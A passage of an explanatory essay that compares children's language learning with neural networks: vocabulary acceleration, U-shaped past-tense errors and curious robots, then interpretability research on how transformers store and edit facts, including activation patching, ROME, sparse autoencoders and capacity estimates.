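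Making the training more childlike hasn't reliably helped either. Competitors who ordered their training text by difficulty, for example from short sentences to long ones, got no consistent improvement. The evidence on speech to children is mixed. A GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES got the same score on BLiMP as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another comparison, training on text that included speech to children gave better results than training on Wikipedia.

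Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and these networks probably learn by different computations. They argue that if a network were a good model of a child, it should matter whether it is trained on a child's input or an encyclopaedia. They may be right, but the BLiMP scores are weak evidence for this, because BLiMP tests common patterns, such as "Mary likes" rather than "Mary like", that occur in almost any English text. Perhaps a child could learn those patterns from an encyclopaedia too.

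## Do children and networks learn at the same pace and make the same mistakes?

Two learners can reach the same final test score in very different ways. One may need a thousand times as much practice as the other, or make mistakes along the way that the other never makes. If children and networks learned by the same process, we would expect them to learn at a similar pace, in a similar order, and to make similar mistakes.

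### The data gap

Children in talkative surroundings hear up to about a million words a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Children who hear little speech get about a tenth of that. The psychologist Michael Frank used such estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) to compare people with the language models of the time.

| Learner | Language taken in |
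|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | about 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | about 60 million words |
| 20-year-old who also reads a lot | about 400 million words |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | about 500 billion tokens |
| Many current models | 1 to 10 trillion words |

The figure for current models comes from *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. At a million words a month, a child would need more than 80,000 years to hear a trillion words.

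These totals exaggerate how much text a network needs for any one skill. A model trained on trillions of words also learns programming languages and much of what is in encyclopaedias, which no three-year-old does. The gap is far smaller for common patterns of English grammar, since BabyLM networks learned many of them from ten million words. But Frank pointed out in 2023 that networks trained on human amounts of text could not pick up a new task from a few examples, while even a child who has heard little speech can learn a new board game at school.

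Frank considered three possible reasons why children need so little language. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and people, or brains that acquire it quickly. Children also see, touch and taste what people talk about. And much of what they hear comes from conversations they take part in, with adults who often simplify their speech. He added that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones. This difference in testing can't fully explain the gap, since adults pass most of the models' tests after far less exposure to language than the models had.

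The networks in the BabyView and BabyLM experiments gained little from pictures or conversation. Children may still benefit from both, because training on single frames and a score for each reply leaves out most of what a child gets from playing and talking with someone.

### Do children learn faster as they go?

The gap could also arise because children become more efficient learners. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, August 2026) tests this with a simple model. Each word has a bucket, and a drop falls into it whenever the child hears the word. The child starts saying the word when the bucket is full, and hard words have bigger buckets. If children do become more efficient, the drops should grow as they get older rather than stay the same size.

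In mathematical form, the model is

odds that a child says a word = *c* × age^κ

The odds are the probability that she says it divided by the probability that she doesn't. The number *c* depends on the child and the word. The exponent κ (kappa) is 1 if the drops stay the same size and more than 1 if they grow. Age can stand in for the total amount of speech because, in four sets of recordings, the number of words children heard per hour hardly changed as they got older.

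Frank estimated the exponent κ from vocabulary checklists (CDIs) that parents had filled in at least three times for each of 1,841 children. The children were between eight months and three years old and learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. The average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five groups he analysed.

Suppose an 18-month-old has a 10% chance of saying "spoon", or odds of 1 to 9. At 24 months she is a third older and has heard about a third more speech. With an exponent of 11, the odds rise by a factor of (24/18)^11, or about 24, and the probability becomes 72%. With an exponent of 1, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.33, and the probability becomes 13%.

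A model with drops of a constant size fits the checklists very badly. To account for both the easy and the hard words, it has to spread the ages at which children learn them from five months to 21 years, although most children say the words on the checklists before they are three. Allowing for acceleration also improved predictions of a child's next checklist. In a test with 371 Norwegian children, the model with acceleration gave the better prediction for 92% of them once it had five earlier checklists.

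Frank then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on transcripts from CHILDES. The largest set had 24 million words, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured each model's loss on 609 checklist words and calculated an exponent for how steeply it fell as the model received more text. He first followed individual models through training, but these went over the same text up to 20 times, which no child does. He therefore also trained 180 separate models on 18 different amounts of text, starting at half a million words. Both methods gave exponents of around 1. When he applied the same calculation to two of the American groups of children, the typical exponents were about 8 and 10, so the difference doesn't come from measuring children and models differently.

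A second comparison used all the words at once. Some of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can be certain of the next word. In Frank's models, each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the avoidable loss, whether the text grew from one million words to two million or from 12 million to 24 million. For children, the corresponding share grew with age, although part of that growth would appear in any learner who is close to knowing every word on the list.

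### What might cause the acceleration

Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years. A child who recognises "spoon" quickly has more time to take in the rest of the sentence. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* pools data from many experiments. Its reviewers noted that children recognised words faster, more accurately and more consistently with age, and that early speed was related to later vocabulary growth. They also noted that an earlier version had left it unclear whether the improvement came from a maturing ability or simply from more experience with the common words in such tests.

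Children also use what they know to learn more. For example, some children who already knew colour words learned something about "chromium" from a casual mention, while children who knew none needed long training to learn "red". Frank suggests that growing knowledge of words, grammar and speakers' intentions could help in this way. But in a 2009 simulation he cites, known words made later ones easier to learn, and this changed the timing of vocabulary growth without by itself making it accelerate, so the idea needs a more specific mechanism.

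Simpler input for younger children is a less likely cause. Parents don't usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and ordering the training text by difficulty has not reliably helped networks.

The checklists record what children say, and many children understand words before they say them. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from learning to talk, which has no counterpart in a network that outputs text. The result also applies to pretraining in small models. A large language model can often use an invented word correctly after one explanation in its prompt, with no change to its weights, but it acquires this ability from far more text than any child hears.

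### Why some models kept pace with children

The vocabulary curves of the First 1,000 Days models closely followed the children's. Raviv and colleagues plotted the curves against age, not the amount of speech the model had received, and tuned the settings to each child, which may explain the apparent conflict with Frank's result.

The models received more speech per day as they got older, so the total they had heard grew faster than their age. If the daily amount rose steadily until 14 months, the total grew about 1.5-fold between 18 and 24 months, while age grew 1.33-fold. On that schedule, an exponent of 11 for age is equivalent to an exponent of about 7.5 for speech heard. Growing input can therefore make a curve look steeper even if the learner gets no better at learning, but not by enough to explain Frank's figures for children.

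The step size mattered more. The researchers timed its increase separately for each child. In the bucket analogy, they made the drops bigger as the child's vocabulary began to grow faster. The models' learning accelerates as the children's does, but at least partly because the researchers built the acceleration in.

One of their experiments varied the amount of speech at a fixed age. Coral's model knew far more words at 24 months with 70% of the speech from her home than with 30%, but this isn't clear evidence of accelerating returns. Less speech also meant fewer gradient steps, so the 30% model may not have reached the point in its schedule where the steps become large. The cut-off for counting a word as learned can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. A better test would keep the step size constant and plot words learned against hours of speech.

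### Which words and structures come first

Children's early words include "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum", while a language model's include "on", "you" and "his". Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, takes the children's words from parents' reports and the models' from a 2022 study by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen. Chang and Bergen found that models learn words largely in order of frequency, so words with a mainly grammatical purpose come early. We would expect this from pretraining, because each occurrence of a word is another chance to adjust its probability. Children hear "the" far more often than "bottle", but "bottle" names something they can see and want.

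Children and networks seem more alike in the order they learn sentence structures. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) compared 48 GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia articles with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to six years. The children typically mastered simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then sentences with a clause inside them, such as "The boy that I saw sang". Of the 48 models, 46 learned to match subjects and verbs in these structures in the same order.

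This is less impressive than it sounds, because three structures can come in only six orders, so a learner has a one-in-six chance of matching the children by luck. The 48 models also aren't 48 independent confirmations, since they shared a design and training text and tended to learn everything in a similar order. The researchers also used different measures, counting a child as having learned a structure if it appeared in a recording of her speech, but testing the models on whether they preferred the right form of the verb.

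The models also relied on a shortcut in the hardest structure. In "The cat that the boy sees is hungry", a model can get "is" right by matching it to "boy", the nearest noun before the embedded verb, instead of "cat". The same shortcut gives the wrong answer in "The cats that the boy sees are hungry". On sentences like the second one, the models did no better than chance, and they barely reached chance on the corresponding questions. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of them right. Evanson and colleagues add that simple sentences are both less complex and more common, and either could explain why they are learned first.

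The models also improved on easy and hard structures at the same time, but at different speeds. If an observer counts a skill as learned once it passes a certain level, the faster-improving skill will pass first, and the two will seem to be learned in stages even though both improved from the start. Recordings of children are too sparse to show whether their stages arise in this way.

In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn verb meanings before grammar. They trained GPT-2 models on equal amounts of speech to children, conversation between adults, Wikipedia and other written English. They tested each verb with pairs of sentences, such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "sit" replaced by an unsuitable verb, "try". The models became good at telling such pairs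 apart before they could reliably match verbs to their subjects, especially if trained on speech to children.

Children also use single words before they combine them. But the network can choose "sit" because "stool" is nearby, even if it has not learned what sitting is. Its order of learning may therefore depend on which test is easier to pass using simple clues from neighbouring words.

In October 2026, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* reported a more demanding comparison of the order in which children and language models learn words. The researchers first predicted when children learn each word from how frequent it is, how concrete its meaning is and what word class it belongs to. They then added the order in which their models had learned the words, but this didn't improve the predictions by the standard they had set beforehand. Their measure, which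 penalises extra predictors, had to fall by more than 2, and it rose by 0.66.

The researchers also tried to predict the vocabularies of 20 individual children, using models trained on speech from each child's own home. The models helped slightly in predicting which words the child could say, but how often each word occurred helped slightly more. Once the researchers controlled for frequency, the models no longer helped. The models were small and trained on little text, so larger ones might do better. So far, the order in which models learn words adds nothing useful to predictions based on a few basic facts about the words.

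### Went, goed, went

Many children say "went" correctly at first, later say "goed" some of the time, and finally settle on "went". Psychologists call "goed" an overregularization, because the child has given an irregular verb the regular ending. They call the decline and recovery in accuracy a U-shaped curve. Adults don't say "goed", so children can't be repeating what they have heard.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that made mistakes of this kind, described in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). It received the sounds of a verb and produced the sounds of its past tense. They didn't give it a rule about "-ed" or a list of exceptions. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned these well. Then they added 410 verbs, most of them regular. The network began to put regular endings on irregular verbs it had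 got right before, but recovered with further training.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the modellers had caused the dip by changing the training. The share of irregular verbs fell abruptly from 80% to 20%, and no similar change occurs in parents' speech. Pinker and Prince also noted that the network sometimes produced bizarre forms, such as "membled" for "mailed". Because it received only sounds, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

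On one account, children have a rule that adds "-ed" and a memory for irregular forms. Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but a child who fails to retrieve it applies the rule and says "goed". She can't make this mistake before she has learned the rule, which explains why her earliest past tenses are correct.

In 1992 Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past tenses in the speech of 83 children. The median child regularised only 2.5% of them, so for most children the dip in accuracy is shallow. The share of regular verbs in parents' speech did not jump when the errors began. Both findings were hard to reconcile with the 1986 network, and the low error rate is consistent with the idea that "goed" is an occasional failure of memory.

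Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman showed in the early 1990s that a network can get worse at individual irregular verbs and then improve without a sudden change in its training. Their network had an extra layer of units and learned invented verbs. In one study it received all of them from the start, and in another it began with 20 and gradually received more. The declines and recoveries came at different times for different verbs.

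In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell answered some of the other objections with a more modern network that processed each verb one sound at a time. It learned almost all its training verbs and handled new regular ones well. But a year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that copies of this network with different starting weights produced different past tenses for invented verbs, and matched people's choices less closely than previously thought.

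Bolhuis and colleagues object that only children go through stages of using structures absent from the speech around them. Networks that turn "bring" into "brang" are a partial counterexample, because they also produce forms absent from their training data. But past tenses are single words, and the objection also covers larger structures.

### Robots with two odd commands

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, found a U-shaped curve in robots that learn to act rather than to produce verbs. The robots are simulated and look like small truck cranes. They learn to follow commands such as "push left red pillar", built from six verbs, six colours and five objects. Herald Business reports that *Science Advances* has since published the study.

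Researchers gave robots a reward for carrying out a command. Some robots also got a reward for actions with consequences they didn't predict, which the researchers call curiosity. After training on 60 of the 180 possible commands, curious robots succeeded on 85% of the others and robots without curiosity on 41%. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 81%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster.

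The number of words mattered more. When the researchers cut the vocabulary so that only 48 commands were possible, and again trained the robots on a third of them, success on the rest fell to 29%. A robot trained on "red" with many verbs and objects has more chances to learn what "red" adds to a command. A similar effect might help explain why children's word learning accelerates, though the experiment tested new combinations of familiar words, not new words.

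To create exceptions, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. A robot told to watch the magenta pillar had to go near the green pole to succeed, and a robot told to go near the green pole had to watch the magenta pillar. Nine of ten robots did fairly well on these commands early on, then got worse, then improved beyond their first level. Ten robots trained without the swap simply improved. Since the swap was the difference between the groups, the comparison is good evidence that the exceptions caused the dip, but it doesn't show that curiosity contributed.

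The researchers also examined how one robot represented the commands. Halfway through training, its representation of "watch magenta pillar" was close to those of the other "watch" commands, as though "watch" had its usual meaning. By the end, it had moved close to the "be near" commands. This is direct evidence of overgeneralization inside the robot, and nobody has such evidence for a child who says "goed".

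Tinker and colleagues compare the change with representational redescription, Annette Karmiloff-Smith's idea that children reorganise what they know into a more usable form. The evidence does not fully support this comparison. In her account, knowledge "in the system" becomes available "to the system", but a command can move to a different group without the robot gaining any access to what it has learned. The recovery was also incomplete. After 60,000 rounds of training, success on the swapped commands averaged 51% and ranged from 5% to 90% across robots.

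### One curve, two explanations

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a network can produce the dip. Suppose "go" activates connections specific to that verb, which favour "went", and connections shared with many verbs, which favour "-ed". Softmax turns the strengths of these two sets of connections into a probability of saying "went".

| Stage | Strength of "went" | Strength of "-ed" | Probability of "went" |
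|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Late | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |

At first the network has learned little about either "went" or "goed". Each regular verb in its training then strengthens the shared connections that produce "-ed", and "goed" becomes more probable than "went", even though the connections for "went" have also grown stronger. Whenever "went" is the right answer, the gap between its probability and 1 produces a gradient step that raises that probability, and eventually "went" becomes the more probable form again.

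The same numbers also fit Pinker and Prince's account. The first column of strengths could describe how well a child remembers "went", and the second how readily she applies a rule for "-ed". The probabilities would follow the same U-shaped curve. To produce this curve, a learner needs only to pick up some exceptions early, acquire a general pattern that conflicts with them, and then get enough practice to keep the two apart. Many mechanisms meet these conditions, so a shared curve doesn't show that a child and a network use the same mechanism.

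The accounts differ in their more detailed predictions. If "-ed" comes from shared connections, people should be more confident about the past tense of an invented verb when it sounds like many regular verbs they know. If it comes from a rule that ignores sound, resemblance to regular verbs shouldn't matter. Both accounts allow "brang", because Pinker and Prince accept that irregular verbs can influence one another in memory. The useful evidence therefore comes from how people treat regular verbs, where they make the fewest mistakes.

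## Where does a network store what it has learned?

The dispute over "goed" is about what a learner has stored. Researchers can only infer this from speech when they study children, but in a network they can read and change any weight. However, the weights have no labels, a large language model has billions of them, and the model's explanation of an answer may be wrong. To find out where a model stores a fact, researchers have to work out what the weights do while the model produces the answer.

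### One fact, from name to answer

Suppose a model receives "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and predicts "German". Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a network in which each token has its own representation, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds two things to that list:

new representation = old representation + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time, so any new information it adds must come from its own weights.

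Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced about 1,200 facts through each of two models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. They describe three steps, which can be seen when a model completes a sentence about Merkel's mother tongue. Early layers add information about Merkel to the last token of her name. Information about the requested attribute, mother tongue, passes to the last token of the prompt, "is". Attention at "is" then picks out the matching attribute, "German", from the information at her name.

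To check the first step, the researchers used the model's output layer to turn its representation of a name into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about whoever or whatever it named. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off ten early feed-forward layers at the name, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention there.

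To study the other steps, the researchers blocked the flow of information to the last token. Blocking information from the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers, so the last token seems to receive information about the question before it receives the answer.

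In the last step, attention does more than copy a word from the name's position. Just before attention brought the right answer to the top, that answer ranked about 1,000th, on average, among the possible words at that position. The researchers saw attention do this for 68% of the facts they tested in GPT-2, so the account leaves out nearly a third of them. The word rankings are also only approximate, especially in early layers.

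### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. An earlier paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), proposed the main account of how they store knowledge. Each of the thousands of units in such a layer has incoming weights, which form its key, and outgoing weights, which form its value. The layer's output is

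output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the representation that enters the layer, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of unit i. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and the function f typically sets negative products to zero. The output is therefore a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well the input matches its key.

Suppose the representation of "Angela Merkel" matches a key for German politicians with a strength of 3, a key for scientists with a strength of 1 and a key for footballers with a strength of −2. The value for German politicians is 2 for "German" and 1 for "Berlin", and the value for scientists is 2 for "physics". The layer multiplies each value by the strength of its match, so it adds 6 to "German", 3 to "Berlin" and 2 to "physics". The value for footballers adds nothing because its match is negative. Since the layer adds several attributes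 at once, a later step has to select one.

Real keys can respond to several patterns. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that matched each key best. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. One key responded to text that ended in "substitutes", and another to text about television shows. On average, the students found 3.6 patterns per key.

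The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the word a value favoured most was the next word in its key's best-matching passage at most 3.5% of the time. This is far above chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of those memories. Unlike the Jets and Sharks network, which had a unit for Lance, a language model doesn't seem to have a unit for Merkel.

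Attention may store facts as well. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, presents storage in feed-forward layers and in attention as the two main hypotheses. The 2023 study of Merkel-type facts found some evidence for both. When attention picked out the answer, the weights of some part of the attention system already linked the name to the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J.

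### Testing an account by replacing activity

A unit that responds to German politicians may have no effect on whether the network answers "German". Researchers test for an effect by disabling part of the network's activity or replacing it with activity from another run. The second method is called activation patching.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where a model keeps a fact. They ran the model three times on each sentence. The first run was normal. In the second they added random numbers to the name's initial representation, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third they spoiled the name again but restored one piece of activity from the normal run. The measure was

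effect of restoring = probability of the right answer with the piece restored − probability without it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the same method. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the name was corrupted, the probability fell to 0.001. If restoring the original activity at one layer raises the probability again, that activity carries information about the answer.

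Across 1,000 facts, corrupting the name lowered the probability GPT-2 gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the representation at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention output recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts as the model processes the end of a name.

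Restoring a layer's activity and blocking it are different tests. If two layers can each supply the answer, restoring activity in either one may recover the answer, but blocking only one may have no effect because the other can still supply it.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts. Their method, ROME, edits only the outgoing weights of one feed-forward layer. It first records the activity k that a name produces in the layer's units. It then searches for an output v that would make the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. Finally it changes the weights W so that k produces v. In its simplest form, the change is

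new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The weights change in proportion to v − Wk, the difference between the desired output and the present one, as in the lesson about the cat. ROME also adjusts this change for how other inputs use the same units, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

The researchers tested the editing method by inserting false facts one at a time. After an edit, GPT-2 almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased questions. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not shift to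 medicine.

Editing a fact in a model's weights changes less than a change of belief would. The edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse statement need separate edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes an edit that changes "dentist" to "lawyer" after "To treat my toothache, I should see a". Such edits succeeded on the wording they targeted but did much worse with synonyms and reversed statements. These results don't settle whether the old answer survives somewhere in the weights.

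### The best place to edit

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, in the middle layers they had identified by tracing, and took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 individual facts in GPT-J, comparing how much restoring a layer's activity brought back the right answer with how well an edit to that layer worked. If editing works best where a fact is stored, the two measures should rise together.

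The tracing results didn't predict how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation could be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing to predict. But they got similar results with rephrased questions, with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact. Across these variants, the tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

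They suggest this is because information builds up over many layers, so a change at one layer can override what the others add. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but not that the original answer came from that layer.

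### Several layers and a backup route

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg asked which layers a model needs to retrieve a given fact. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models with eight billion weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

For the Merkel sentence, they first looked for the earliest layer after which the name needed no more processing. They copied the name's representation from one layer into all the later ones and checked whether the model still predicted "German". In their illustration, it did from layer 9 onward.

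Next, the researchers tested which layers they could skip. They passed the name's initial representation straight to a later layer and filled the skipped layers with activity from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". When they jumped to layer 5, the model wrongly predicted "English". When they jumped to layer 4, the answer stayed right, so the name didn't need to be processed in the layers before it. From layer 4 they jumped to layer 8, always choosing the longest jump that kept the answer right. The layers where the jumps landed formed the route for that fact.

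To look for a backup, they repeated the search without requiring the route to end as early as the first one had.

| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which the main route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main route | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different, backup route | 80% | 83% |
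| Average length of the backup route | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The lengths count the name's initial representation as one step. In both models, most facts needed several layers. These layers were usually not all adjacent in Qwen3, but in Llama 3.1 they were all adjacent in two-thirds of the main routes. For about a third of the facts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of one route to the end of the other and still get the right answer. Their search didn't try every combination, so there may be routes they didn't find.

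Hochman and colleagues call the common view, that specific feed-forward layers store the facts, "simplistic and misleading", and conclude that storage and retrieval are far from well understood. Their results are strong evidence that no single layer holds everything a model needs to recall a fact. But they don't show that each layer on a route holds part of the fact. One layer might supply "German", while another only puts the representation of the name into a form that later layers can use.

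This could also explain the mismatch Hase and colleagues found. An edit may work because it changes a stage the answer has to pass through, even if the information came from elsewhere. The backup routes are harder to interpret. They work when researchers force the model to use them, but Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model normally uses them.

### Concepts that share units

Concepts such as "dog" or "French" are harder to find in a network than a fact such as Merkel's mother tongue, which has a right answer that researchers can test. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't count on finding a separate unit for each concept. One explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property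 of the input, such as being in French, and the dimensions are the numbers in a representation.

Even a single number can represent two features. Suppose positive values mean that a text is in French and negative values mean that it mentions a dog. A value of +3 then means "strongly French" and −2 means "a dog, fairly prominent". In a French text about a dog, these two values add up to +1, and the network treats the text as slightly French with no dog. When both features are rare, they seldom occur together, so the network can represent an extra feature with only occasional errors.

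Representations in real models have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across all of those numbers. There can be more directions than numbers if the directions overlap a little, but then reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

A unit can have several meanings without superposition. Suppose that in a network with two units, French text raises both by the same amount, while a mention of a dog raises the first and lowers the second by that amount. The first unit responds to both features, but their directions are perpendicular, so the network could read each feature perfectly.

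To find the directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity by adding up a few directions from a long list. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used a list with four times as many directions as the representation had numbers in its main experiments, and the autoencoder could use 64 at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to name the feature. They hope these features will be easier to interpret than the units.

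### How much do the extracted features explain?

The usual measure is the share of the variation in a model's activity that the autoencoder can rebuild. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan showed that this measure can be misleading. Their autoencoders for one Qwen model rebuilt 99.96% of the variation, but almost 99.9% of it lay along a single direction, because a few numbers in the model's representations are enormous at certain tokens. Earlier work suggests that these numbers depend little on the text and help steer attention.

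The autoencoders rebuilt the main direction almost perfectly but missed 33% of the variation outside it. That variation was only about 0.11% of the total, so the missed part was about 0.04% of the total. In the other, less extreme models reported, standard autoencoders of the same kind missed at least 12% of the variation outside the main direction.

Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders on the same activity from different random starting points. If the extracted features belong to the model, they should appear each time, especially those that matter most to its predictions. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. The dominant direction again caused the mismatch, because each run rebuilt it from a different set of pieces. When they removed that direction before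 training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match. But only 44% to 68% of all features did, so much of what an autoencoder finds still depends on chance.

The share that these features explain also varies between layers of the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, on its test sentences, autoencoders missed 6% of the variation at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22, so no single percentage describes the whole model.

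Rebuilding activity is also different from explaining it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the autoencoders' directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet the autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. They add that people may be able to describe a feature well even if the network doesn't use it. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes. The result in the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the autoencoder adds little to what people could learn from the original feed-forward units.

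### How many facts fit?

Researchers can estimate how much a network stores without knowing where. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two estimates from 2025. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and estimated that they store about 2 bits per parameter (essentially, per weight). John Morris and colleagues tried to separate memorised data from general patterns, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At these rates, a model with eight billion weights could hold 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes.

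A single fact takes few bits to store. If an institution could have been founded in any of about 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. At the estimated rates, this is the capacity of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 weights.

These figures count against the idea that each fact has its own unit. In the 16-layer model with 65,536 keys, each key and each value consists of 1,024 weights. At 2 bits per weight, a key-value pair can store 4,096 bits, or about 450 founding years. A network that used a pair for a single fact would waste nearly all of that space. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *MLPs are Hebbians* that accounts with one fact per unit can't explain why language models store facts as efficiently as they do.

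They propose a different picture of the same layers. In a Hebbian memory, storing a fact adds a small amount to many weights at once, and the facts lie on top of one another:

W = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

Here kⱼ is the pattern for a name and vⱼ the pattern for its answer. An input that resembles kⱼ retrieves mostly vⱼ, plus some interference from the other facts. Garcia and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a feed-forward layer is mathematically equivalent to this kind of memory, once they correct for correlations among its units. They also built such layers that stored facts at close to the theoretical limit. In a small demonstration, they changed a transformer's facts by replacing its feed-forward layer with a new one. This worked almost perfectly, while earlier editing methods scored as low as 30% when 10% of the facts had to change.

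It isn't obvious how such efficient storage fits with the backup routes, since a complete second copy of every fact would double the space needed. Perhaps the two routes share much of the same stored information, or perhaps the models that Hochman and colleagues tested were far from full.

There is also evidence that a model's size limits how many facts it can recall. Li asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, up to 1,400 questions, many about very obscure facts. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of right answers. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model can't work out a fact such as the year an obscure journal started, so it has to store it.

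Capacity limits how much a model can store but doesn't determine which facts it learns. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had labelled every mention they could find of a person, place or other subject. During training, the models both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. They learned facts better when the text named the subject than when it used a phrase such as "the team". The researchers say the process that turns training text into stored knowledge is poorly understood.

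### What is known and unknown

For short factual sentences, in the open models that researchers have examined, experiments support the following:

- Early feed-forward layers add most of the information about a subject at the last token of its name, and attention often brings the answer to the end of the sentence.
- Changing the weights of one layer can change a chosen answer, but the success of the edit doesn't show that the layer stored the old one.
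- Most facts need several layers, and about four in five have a second route that works when researchers force the model to use it.
- Many units respond to several unrelated things, and one fact per unit is too inefficient to account for how much models store.

Several questions remain open:

- Which weights hold a particular fact, and how do feed-forward layers and attention share the work?
- Do models use the backup routes when nobody interferes with them?
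- How many features does a model have, and what does the activity that autoencoders miss contribute to its answers?
- How does training put a fact in place, and why does the model later lose some facts?
- Do the largest current models store facts in the same way as the much smaller ones in most of these experiments?

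## Where does a child's brain store a word?

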